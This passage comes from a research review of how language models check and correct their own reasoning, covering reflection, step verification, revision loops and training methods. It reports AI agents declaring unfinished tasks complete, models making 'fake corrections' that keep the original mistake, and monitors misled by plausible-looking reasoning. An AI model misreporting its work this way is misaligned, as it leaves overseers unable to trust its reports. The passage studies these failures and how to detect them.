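| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

Averaged over the benchmarks, the eight models corrected a net 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers. Qwen3-8B corrected most of its mistakes on MATH-500, the easiest set, but almost none on AIME 2024. The MATH-500 figure is probably too high, because if the extractor takes an intermediate value as the first answer, the real answer that follows looks like a correction. Only 7.8% of first answers were wrong, so a few such extraction errors would change the figure a lot.

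An intervention by Kang and colleagues supports the view that reflection does some good. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector model found a candidate answer, which saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of that loss may come from the detector stopping the model too early, since accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points even though reflection had added only 0.4 points.

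Liu and colleagues cut some reflection by blocking the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability, because reflections that merely affirm earlier work tend to begin with a low-probability word. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% with nearly the same accuracy. The result is compatible with Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" helps models correct errors, because Tsui added it immediately after a known error.

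Other studies found even fewer corrections. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two models make after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed a mistake.

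Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones. Their percentages leave out cases where both were right, so they aren't shares of the wrong first solutions, although the paper sometimes treats them that way. Recalculating the percentages on that basis shows that later solutions fixed 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA.

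Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, whereas Kang and colleagues found an average gain for all eight models. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, and a model can write a bad second solution but still give its first answer at the end.

Training models to reason at length raises their scores even though reflection corrects little. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points from first answers and 0.3 from reflection. A higher score after such training is therefore not evidence of better self-evaluation.

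### Why a check can leave the error in place

Many errors occur long before the model checks its answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the reasoning traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into segments and used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to judge whether each was valid. Over 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one segment was invalid. The model then wrote many more segments that were coherent but built on the mistake.

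Errors appear concentrated early in failed traces partly because those traces were much longer than successful ones. The longer a model continues after an error, the earlier the error falls as a share of the trace. The pattern still matters for checking, because a judge that looks only at the current step will approve most of the steps after the mistake.

Returning to an earlier step helps only if the model can do better on the second attempt. Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid segment and sampled several continuations. In just over 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the other cases, this small model probably needed new information or a better approach.

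A model may not repair an error even after being told about it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces that pointed out early errors, and sorted the responses into true corrections, refusals, and "fake corrections", in which the model changes the wording but continues from the original mistake. While the model was still on its first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake, 31.1% were refusals, and fewer than 5% were true corrections.

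In the polynomial example, a correction would be fake if the model wrote that $3q = 24p-36$ is wrong and then kept using its simplified form, $q = 8p-12$. So an auditor shouldn't count "I see the mistake" as a correction without checking which value of $q$ the later lines use.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes diagnoses an error correctly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a geometry problem gives the area of a quadrilateral as 288, but the model's coordinates give the triangle containing it an area of 81. The model detects the contradiction, traces it to coordinates taken from code for a diagram that wasn't drawn to scale, and starts again. Identifying the cause gives it a basis for changing its approach on the next attempt.

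Chen and colleagues then tried to produce more reflection of this kind. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each trace after the first wrong answer, and added instructions and examples to get the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62. This is strong evidence that they were able to correct many of the errors they had originally left uncorrected. But a plain second attempt might also have corrected some of them, and because every case began with a wrong answer, the test can't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

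Newer models may also check themselves better. Self-checking was associated with correct answers in MiniMax-M2's traces, but not in those of the older DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax-M2 still seldom looked for the cause of an error. It may also reason better in general, so the association doesn't prove that checking raised its accuracy.

All these studies used open-weight models, partly because researchers can read their unaltered traces. A team using a closed model may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. The team can still measure how often the final answers are wrong, but it can't tell whether the model missed an error or noticed it and failed to fix it.

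### Reasoning from an out-of-date state

A model can also judge an individual step correctly but be wrong about the current state of the problem. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, use the term "state staleness" for cases where the model continues from an outdated state that its own earlier steps have already changed. One of their examples is single-linkage clustering, a procedure that repeatedly merges the two groups of points whose nearest members are closest together.

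Take four points on a line: A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7. The correct procedure is short.

1. A and B are closest, at distance 1, so they merge into {A, B}.
2. The nearest pair of groups is now {A, B} and C, because B and C are 2 apart. They merge into {A, B, C}.
3. D joins last, at distance 4.

A model with a stale state does the first step correctly but then treats B as still separate. It writes "the next smallest distance is B to C, which is 2, so merge B and C" and creates {B, C}. B is now in two groups, and every later merge may be wrong. The distance and the choice of the smallest one are both correct, so a verifier that checks only the calculation will accept the step. To reject it, the verifier has to compare the step with the current list of groups.

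Lu and colleagues distinguish this from two other errors. In an execution error, the plan is sound but the model gets a sum or lookup wrong, as in 7 + 8 = 14. In an unfaithful conclusion, the final answer doesn't match the reasoning before it, as when a model derives $x = 5$ but concludes that $x = 7$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this kind of error in the Game of 24. It tried many combinations, but when it had to list its attempts at the end, it included only a few. Checking every step would not catch this, because the error is in the summary.

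A model can also stop a search before it has covered everything. Lu and colleagues had six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, list all the distinct orderings of a set of items. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually began to miss some. Short tests can hide this weakness, as a simple formula shows. Suppose a search has $d$ levels of two-way choices and $m$ valid answers, and at each choice the model drops the branch it needs with probability $p$. If the answers are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

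$$1-\left(1-(1-p)^{d-1}\right)^m$$

With $p = 0.05$ and ten valid answers, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 10 but only 57% of the time at a depth of 50. The formula gives only the chance of finding one answer. When a task requires all of them, one dropped branch is enough to make a claim of completeness false.

### Agents that treat unfinished work as done

An agent makes a false success report when it declares a task or subtask complete and it isn't. This is a false acceptance of the work as a whole. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example from a text game in which an agent finds and moves objects. At step 7, the agent notes that a book is not where it looked. Later, without having found the book, it declares the book ready to be placed. As with the clustering error, the mistake can be detected only by comparing the later claim with the earlier step.

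That error was planted in the benchmark by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao's audit shows that such errors can mislead anyone choosing a monitor. A simple classifier that read each step's words separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs of this agent, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 58.8%. Language models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

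On another benchmark, a similar word-based classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of the errors that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A team building a monitor for false success therefore also needs to test it on natural errors, using failed runs from its own agent.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen notice real mistakes and recover from them. The researchers started from failed runs by 12 agents. Experts found the action that caused each failure and removed any unrelated mistakes before it. The researchers then replayed each run up to that action, or up to five steps beyond it, and let the agent under test take over. A vision-language model judged from the agent's first response whether the agent had recognised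 the error.

| Agent | Recognised the error | Completed the task after taking over at once | Completed the task after taking over five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.1 failed to recognise about two-thirds of the errors. Adding Jedi-7B, a model that locates items on the screen, hardly changed that figure but more than doubled the success rate straight after the mistake. Much of GPT-5.1's difficulty must therefore have been in carrying out repairs, so better self-evaluation would have solved only part of the problem.

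Delay made recovery harder for every agent, with success rates 39% to 64% lower in relative terms after five more steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that by then the computer's state is further from the goal and the misleading history affects the agent's next decisions. They also found that agents recovered much less often from planning errors and from misjudging their progress than from simple execution errors. A missed click is often visible on the next screen, but a subtask wrongly marked complete may leave no visible sign until a later step depends on it.

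These recognition rates only approximate false-acceptance rates, because nobody asked the agents for a verdict, and an agent that noticed the error without mentioning it counted as unaware. Most of the mistakes also came from agents other than the one being tested.

To measure false success directly, an auditor needs the agent's final claim and an independent check of the result. As with GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, the audit should report both the share of failed tasks that the agent claimed as successes and the share of its success claims that were false. It should separately count runs that end at a step limit without a claim.

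The check should examine the state of the environment, for example by running the tests or confirming that the file exists. A language model that reads the log is a poor substitute. Advani (2026), cited by Xu and Gao, found that such judges accept failed runs that end in confident language. The same check works for subtasks if the system saves the environment's state each time the agent marks one complete.

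## Changing the prompt to get better verdicts

A better prompt can make a model accept fewer of its own errors, but the model usually rejects more correct work too, and final accuracy rises only a little. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that can be checked separately. The remedies below start with the cheapest. They were tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, so a team with a newer model should rerun the comparisons on its own steps.

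### Asking about one kind of error at a time

RLoT scores modelling and calculation separately and lets the model answer "Unsure", which requires no extra model call. The separate questions are meant to counter general leniency, because a model can easily answer "correct" to one broad question without checking anything in particular.

Hao and colleagues argue that specific questions are more reliable than a single judgement, but they didn't test RLoT with a single question, so they haven't measured how asking separate questions affects false acceptance.

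The closest evidence is older. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, had GPT-3.5 check solutions to 100 multiple-choice maths questions with several prompts.

| What the model has to do | Balanced accuracy (50% is chance) |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Judge each step, given everything before it | 57.2% |
| Look for three kinds of error in each step, given only the relevant information | 63.1% |
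| The same, with a worked example in the prompt | 64.2% |
| Derive each step again and compare (the SelfCheck method) | 66.7% |

The third prompt names grounding, reasoning and calculation errors, which resembles RLoT's approach. But it also removes irrelevant context, so either change could explain the gain of about six points.

An "Unsure" option helps only if the model uses it more often for faulty steps than for correct ones, and if the controller handles "Unsure" steps differently. A team can check the first condition with the frozen, labelled steps from its audit. If the model marks 10% of correct steps and 10% of faulty steps "Unsure", the controller can't use that verdict to distinguish faulty steps from correct ones.

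### Restarting before the first faulty step

If a model rejects its answer but can't locate the error, it may revise the wrong part and leave the error in place. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* introduces Thought-ICS, a method for addressing this problem.

1. The prompt asks for one observation, calculation or deduction, followed by an end marker. The system repeats this until the model gives an answer.
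2. The model judges whether the answer is correct.
3. If it rejects the answer, it gets its steps back as a numbered list and has to name the first faulty one, or 0 if it finds none.
4. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain. The cycle then returns to judging the answer.

In one example, a third of the particles with a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close their speed is to that of light) survive long enough to reach a detector, and the task is to find the factor at which two-thirds would survive. The model set up the problem wrongly in step 6 but identified step 10 as the error, so its second attempt kept the mistake and reached the same wrong answer. It then identified step 6, started again from step 5 and got the right answer, about 54.

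Restarting from a point after the error keeps the error in the solution, whereas going back further than necessary only repeats some correct work. Across all the models, new attempts were two to four times as likely to succeed when the steps they kept were free of errors. The models restarted early enough about 63% of the time, compared with 42% when they had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary solution. These figures are approximate because three other language models supplied the reference locations of the errors, and all three agreed on only half of them.

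The study covered eight models and six benchmarks. It reports a gain of 20% to 40% when an oracle that knows the right answers judges in place of the model. The table averages the published results for the five benchmarks that have figures for every method.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 40.6% |
| Separate steps, no correction | 48.5% |
| Thought-ICS, with the model judging its own answers | 47.4% |
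| The same, with a safeguard described below | 49.6% |
| Thought-ICS, with an oracle judging the answers | 67.3% |

Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test of self-correction starts from the best first answer the model can give. Here that makes the baseline 48.5%, not 40.6%. From that baseline, correction added about 19 points with the oracle and 1 point when the model judged itself. The difference of roughly 18 points is an estimate of how much accuracy this system lost to false verdicts, both false acceptances and false rejections.

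The estimate is probably somewhat high because an oracle lets the model keep trying until it happens to be right, which is especially easy with multiple-choice questions. But the oracle added about 18 points on the three benchmarks without answer options, so eliminating options can't explain most of the gain.

The eight-point gain from writing separate steps may come partly from a larger token limit. The researchers capped ordinary solutions at 2,048 tokens but allowed up to 100 separate steps of up to 500 tokens each. The largest gains were on hard competition problems with the two GPT-OSS models, which tend to reason at length and may have needed the extra tokens.

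When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 31.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 33.1% of the right ones. The loop spoiled 10.9% of the first answers that were right and corrected only 6.2% of those that were wrong. Most of the damage came from two of the three ways a run could end:

| How the run ended | Right first answers spoiled | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
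| The model rejected its answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The run reached the limit on rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The safeguard is to return the first answer whenever a run ends in either of the last two ways. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 61% to 30% in the loop without the safeguard, and adding it raised accuracy to 63%. Any system with a revision loop can use this rule without extra computation. But the rule protects only against false rejection. If the model approves a wrong first answer, the run ends immediately and returns that answer.

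### Deriving the step again without seeing it

SelfCheck tries to prevent anchoring by making the model produce its own version of a step before comparing it with the original. It uses four separate calls for each step.

1. The model states in one sentence what the step is trying to do, without copying it.
2. It lists the earlier steps and parts of the question that the step depends on.
3. In a new context, it carries out the stated aim using only those items. It doesn't see the original step.
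4. It compares the two results and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or isn't directly related.

In an example from Miao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly reached $6x = x^2+y^2$ but then completed the square wrongly, writing $(x-\tfrac32)^2+y^2=\tfrac94$, a circle of radius 3/2. When the model completed the square again without seeing that line, it got the correct radius, 3, and comparing the two results exposed the error.

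SelfCheck doesn't reject a solution outright after one bad result, because the checks themselves can be wrong. If $c$ steps are contradicted and $u$ come back as "not directly related", the solution gets the weight

$$w = \frac{2}{1+e^{\,c+0.3u}}$$

A solution that passes every check has a weight of 1. One contradiction lowers the weight to 0.54, while one "not directly related" verdict lowers it only to 0.85. A weighted vote then chooses among several solutions. RLoT's "Unsure" could likewise count as a fraction of a rejection.

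With two solutions per question, this weighting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 64.6% on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. The unweighted vote is an easy baseline to beat, because when the two answers differ it picks one at random. Hao and colleagues later tried SelfCheck with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four solutions per question. It scored slightly lower than direct answering on two maths benchmarks, but 2.7 points higher on GPQA and 4.3 points higher on StrategyQA.

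Deriving a step again doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake twice. This usually happened when Jin and colleagues hid wrong answers about medical images. GPT-4's results suggest the same problem in mathematics. On GSM8K, checking its own solutions barely changed its accuracy (87.1% before, 86.9% after), while checks by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised it to 88.1%. Miao and colleagues think GPT-3.5's checks helped more because its errors overlapped less with GPT-4's. On harder competition problems, though, GPT-4 was the better checker.

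The method also assumes that all earlier steps are correct. In the polynomial example, it could catch $3q=24p-36$ if the model had reduced the powers of $x$ correctly. If the error was in one of those reductions, the new derivation would start from the same wrong line, and only checking that earlier step could reveal it.

### Looking for a fact that could prove the answer wrong

MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' method for medical images, replaces the general question "is this right?" with a narrow one whose answer could count against the model. It rechecks only answers the model has already accepted. The model first answers the original question again without seeing its earlier answer, which produces a rival answer. Three stages follow, each in a new context.

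1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about the image that would tell the two apart.
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the written observation and both answers in random order, without being told which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

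The system keeps the acceptance only if the model picks the original answer. The system uses the rival answer to show what needs checking, without counting it as a vote.

Nobody in these studies tried the method on arithmetic, but the Mark's garden problem can illustrate it. The model has accepted 10 × 0.8 = 8 purple flowers, and the rival answer is 18. Contrast might produce the question "Are there more purple flowers than yellow ones?" At the Measure stage, the model reads the problem without seeing 8 or 18, finds "80% more purple ones than yellow" and answers yes. Only 18 is more than the ten yellow flowers, so Bind picks it and the system withdraws its acceptance of 8 without the model having to repeat the calculation it got wrong.

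For the polynomial, the rival might be $3q=5p+63$. Under Contrast, the model could be asked for the $x^2$ coefficient it gets when reducing $x^6$. This is also the coefficient of $p$ in the condition on $p$ and $q$. The right value is $-5$, while $3q=24p-36$ implies $-24$. Finding the coefficient still takes some algebra, so the model could repeat the same slip, but it is much less work than deriving the whole equation.

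Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer. Their results by dataset imply a reduction of 19.4 points, and they don't explain the difference. The average false acceptance rate was 71.0% with plain self-evaluation and 44.8% with MirageCheck.

MirageCheck also made the model reject more correct answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random gave a lower balanced accuracy than plain self-evaluation, so MirageCheck did more than make the model stricter.

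Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many steps are faulty. If a system had these error rates and 100 of every 1,000 steps were faulty, MirageCheck would catch 32 more faulty steps but reject 149 more correct ones. The share of accepted steps that are faulty would fall from 8.6% to 6.1%. That could be worthwhile where a false acceptance is very harmful and an unnecessary revision rarely does harm. It probably wouldn't be worthwhile for RLoT, which allows only five actions per attempt.

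The narrow question seems to matter more than hiding the answers. On a subset of one dataset, removing the Contrast stage raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4%, while showing the model both answers during Measure raised it by only about three points.

The full procedure took about nine model calls per answer, and it didn't help every model. In the feedback loop, MedGemma's false acceptances became more common on three of the five datasets.

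Jin and colleagues don't explain what MirageCheck does when the rival repeats the original answer, so anyone reimplementing it also has to decide how to handle that case. On PMC-VQA, rejecting every answer that a fresh solution contradicted reduced false acceptance only to 64.9%. MirageCheck reduced it to 40.3%, so it must also have rejected many answers that a fresh solution would have supported.

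### Asking for the same verdict several times

Asking the same question nine times and taking the majority verdict takes about as much compute as MirageCheck and is much simpler. It helps when a model's verdict on a given step is unstable, but not when the model consistently misses the error.

The Thought-ICS study tried this with nine verdicts per answer and three rules for combining them:

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
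|---|---|---|
| A single verdict says it is wrong | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| At least one of nine does | 5.4% | 69.1% |
| Most of the nine do | 29.8% | 30.1% |
| All nine do | 65.3% | 5.4% |

The nine verdicts on any one answer tended to agree, whether they were right or wrong. A majority vote accepted 29.8% of the wrong answers, hardly better than a single verdict. If the verdicts had been independent, it would have accepted only about 12%. All nine verdicts were rejections for 34.7% of the wrong answers, compared with about 3% if they had been independent.

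This is because some errors are harder to spot than others. Let $r$ be the chance that a single verdict rejects a particular wrong answer. As the number of verdicts grows, the majority will almost always reject that answer if $r$ is above one half and almost always accept it if $r$ is below one half. More votes can therefore reduce false acceptance only to the share of wrong answers for which $r$ is below one half. For example, if a model always rejects two-thirds of its wrong answers and always accepts the rest, its false-acceptance rate stays at 33% regardless of the number of verdicts.

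The other two rules only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Rejecting an answer after a single objection catches nearly all the wrong answers, but also more than two-thirds of the right ones. With this rule, the loop changed 21.4% of initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues also compared MirageCheck with a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts. Among the cases where every method gave a usable verdict, the majority vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. But they ran the test at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply each time, so voting was unlikely to help.

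A team can run a small test to see whether repeated verdicts are worth collecting. The team collects nine verdicts in the deployed setting on each of 50 steps that people have labelled as faulty, then counts the rejections. If most steps get close to zero or close to nine rejections, extra votes will change very little. If many get five, six or seven, a majority vote should catch more errors than a single verdict. But a majority vote would accept faulty steps with only three or four rejections more often than a single verdict does.

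## Training a model to reject its faulty steps

Prompting does little for errors that a model misses every time, but training can change the model's judgement. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to discard some of their own steps. Accuracy on contest mathematics rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and the models generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. Much of the gain depended on how the researchers decided which steps to label as bad.

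### What counts as a bad step

Human judges can label each step as correct or faulty. An audit of false acceptance needs these labels, but they are slow to collect and don't show whether an error affects the answer.

Checking only the final answer is easy because a program can do it, but this gives one label for the whole solution and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. It also makes faulty steps look correct when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

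Xiong and colleagues instead use recoverability, the chance that the generator will still reach the right answer from a given prefix. They estimate it by having the generator continue from the prefix repeatedly, and they judge a step to be bad if recoverability is lower after it than before.

Recoverability measures a step's consequences, not its correctness. In the polynomial problem, starting a long division by hand is valid but gives the model more chances to make a mistake than the shortcut through the roots, so a correct step can lower recoverability. A faulty step may hardly lower it if the model usually corrects the error later. Recoverability also depends on the generator, so a team that changes its generator needs new labels. Recoverability labels suit a system that only has to produce right answers, but a system that writes proofs needs labels for correctness.

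### Why one step's effect is hard to measure

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 16 continuations before a step and 11 of 16 after it. The difference could easily be chance. If the success rate is about $\mu$, the number of continuations needed from each prefix for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

In one solution by Qwen3-14B, recoverability changed by about −0.05 per step on average. With $\mu = 0.5$, detecting a change of that size takes about 1,600 continuations before the step and 1,600 after it. With 16 continuations from each prefix, Xiong and colleagues could detect only 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring prefixes for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

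However, small losses add up. In the same Qwen solution, recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, although no single step caused a statistically clear drop. The researchers therefore compare each prefix with the problem alone rather than with the previous prefix.

### How Self-Step Rejection works

Their method, Self-Step Rejection (SSR), leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It judges steps with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system switches on to score a step and off to write one. Training the adapter has three parts.

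**Labelling the first clear drop.** The gate's training labels depend on a barrier set 30% below the model's starting success rate. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch, the barrier is 56%. A step gets a label only if its estimated success rate is more than one standard error from the barrier. If 13 of 16 continuations from a step succeed (81%), the label is "accept". At 10 of 16 (63%), the estimate is too close to the barrier for a label. At 5 of 16 (31%), the label is "reject", and labelling stops, since later steps may do badly only because of the rejected one. One standard error is a lenient threshold, so some labels will be wrong.

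**Comparing steps from the same prefix.** The step that crosses the barrier may be only the last of several that each did a little harm. A gate trained on these labels alone could also learn to reject anything late in a solution or anything on a hard problem. To prevent this, the researchers sample several candidate steps from one prefix. If the gate gives an acceptable candidate the score $z_i$ and a bad one $z_j$, training adds the penalty

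$$\log\left(1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}\right)$$

which is small when the acceptable step scores well above the bad one. Both steps follow the same prefix, so the gate can reduce the penalty only by telling the steps themselves apart.

**Refining the gate using final answers.** The system then makes eight attempts at each training problem, with some randomness in the gate's decisions. Training makes the decisions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. It compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so decisions aren't reinforced just because a problem is easy.

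Once trained, the system runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a candidate step of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. The gate scores it. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the step joins the prefix.
3. Otherwise the system discards the step and the generator writes another from the same prefix. After eight rejections at one position, the system keeps the candidate with the highest score.
4. After 12 rejections on one problem, the system accepts all further steps without checking them.

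In one contest problem about filling a grid, Qwen3-14B wrongly inferred that the entries in each column of a block had to be different. The gate rejected that step, the next candidate used only the stated rules, and the model reached the right answer, 81. SSR removes a rejected step from the prefix so it can't influence later steps, whereas RLoT's "refine" action leaves the original step there.

Rejections are meant to be rare because most steps do little harm. In one test of 27 candidates from a single prefix, the median recoverability was 0.938, and two candidates were at or below 0.5. When Qwen3-14B ran with the trained gate, the gate rejected 21% of candidates. On 3% of problems, the system used all 12 of its allowed rejections.

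### What the gate gained

The table shows average accuracy over five sets of contest problems. The numbers in brackets are the tokens generated relative to a single attempt. LATTS is an earlier method that uses a separate verifier to reject steps.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
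| LATTS | 56.2% (1.14) | 24.8% (1.12) | 56.3% (1.11) |
| SSR | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

Rejecting steps at random did not help Qwen3-14B, so the benefit came from choosing the right steps to reject. For gpt-oss-20b, voting did better than SSR but used almost six times as many tokens. A vote that stops early when the answers agree scored 70.1% for that model, using 4.68 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

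The choice of which steps to label "reject" affected accuracy most. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the barrier "reject", instead of only the first, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%. From the same 64.6%, it fell to 58.5% without the same-prefix comparison and to 60.0% without refinement by final answers.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The researchers describe the scores as averages over three runs, but the single-attempt baseline scores all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which suggests that they come from one run. Three of the five problem sets are also small, with 30 to 33 problems each. Still, SSR scored higher than the single attempt in all 15 combinations of model and problem set.

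Step length is a more serious limit for a system like RLoT. A segment of 2,048 tokens can contain dozens of equations. Accuracy was about the same with segments of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but it fell to about 54.5% with segments of 256 or 512, no better than without a gate. Xiong and colleagues also didn't compare the gate's decisions with human labels, so their results don't give a false-acceptance rate.

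Training took about 200 hours per model on a server with H200 graphics processors. Voting needs no training, so it may still take less total compute for a system that solves few problems.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can also train a model's written verdicts directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had a model solve problems, used a program to check the answers, and rewarded the model for correctly judging whether its answers were right. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved everything would receive only half the possible reward. This discourages the general leniency common in self-evaluation.

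For comparison, the researchers trained the same models only to solve problems. They then tested all the models' verdicts on solutions written by another model:

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

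Chen and colleagues conclude that when a model learns to solve problems better, its verification doesn't improve to match. The results clearly support this for the two smaller models, but training to solve improved the largest model's verification about as much as training to verify did. Training to verify also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after learning to verify and 38.9% after learning to solve, and its solutions were about a quarter as long after learning to verify.

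These figures don't separate false acceptance from false rejection. The researchers also left out problems that the model failed on every attempt, so the training data lacked the cases where a reliable rejection may be most useful.

A model that is correctly told its solution is wrong may still be unable to fix it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. It failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed its solutions to 7% of those questions. Adding the right final answer to the prompt didn't help, but a step-by-step critique raised the share to 55%.

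Passing the written reasons for RLoT's scores to "refine" would be easy to test. Those reasons would probably help less than the critiques in this test, which came from a separate reward model.

Zhang and colleagues included critique-guided corrections in training. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight benchmarks by about 4.5% compared with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards an attempt for doing better than other attempts at the same problem. When the model wrote its own critiques, it scored 16.7 percentage points higher than with GRPO on AIME 2024, equivalent to five of the 30 problems.

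*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer better steps, then trains it to verify and correct its own work. *Learning to Correct* (2026) rewards a model if any of several attempts succeeds. An external verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, so the model learns to respond to reliable verdicts. A team that plans to replace the verifier with self-evaluation should test the model on its own verdicts.

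### Learning from errors the model has located

Training can also reduce the number of faulty steps the verifier has to catch. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) do this by having the model locate errors in its failed solutions.

1. The model attempts a problem, and a program identifies a failed solution.
2. The model names the first faulty step, as in Thought-ICS.
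3. The system keeps the steps before it and samples four new continuations.
4. Training reinforces the continuations that score above the group's average. It changes the probabilities of the new text only, not those of the steps the system kept.

Restarting at a random step wastes effort on steps where the model has little room to improve. Samanta and colleagues prove that if a share $p$ of the model's reasoning states has substantial room for improvement, restarting only at those states can multiply the guaranteed improvement per update by about $1/p$ and reduce the samples needed by a factor of about $1/p^2$. With $p=0.2$, the guaranteed improvement per update can be about five times as large, and the samples needed can fall to about one twenty-fifth.

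On coding problems, about half of the steps the model named as faulty came after the real error, according to labels from Claude Opus 4.5. When the retained steps still contained the error, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% when the retained steps were free of errors.

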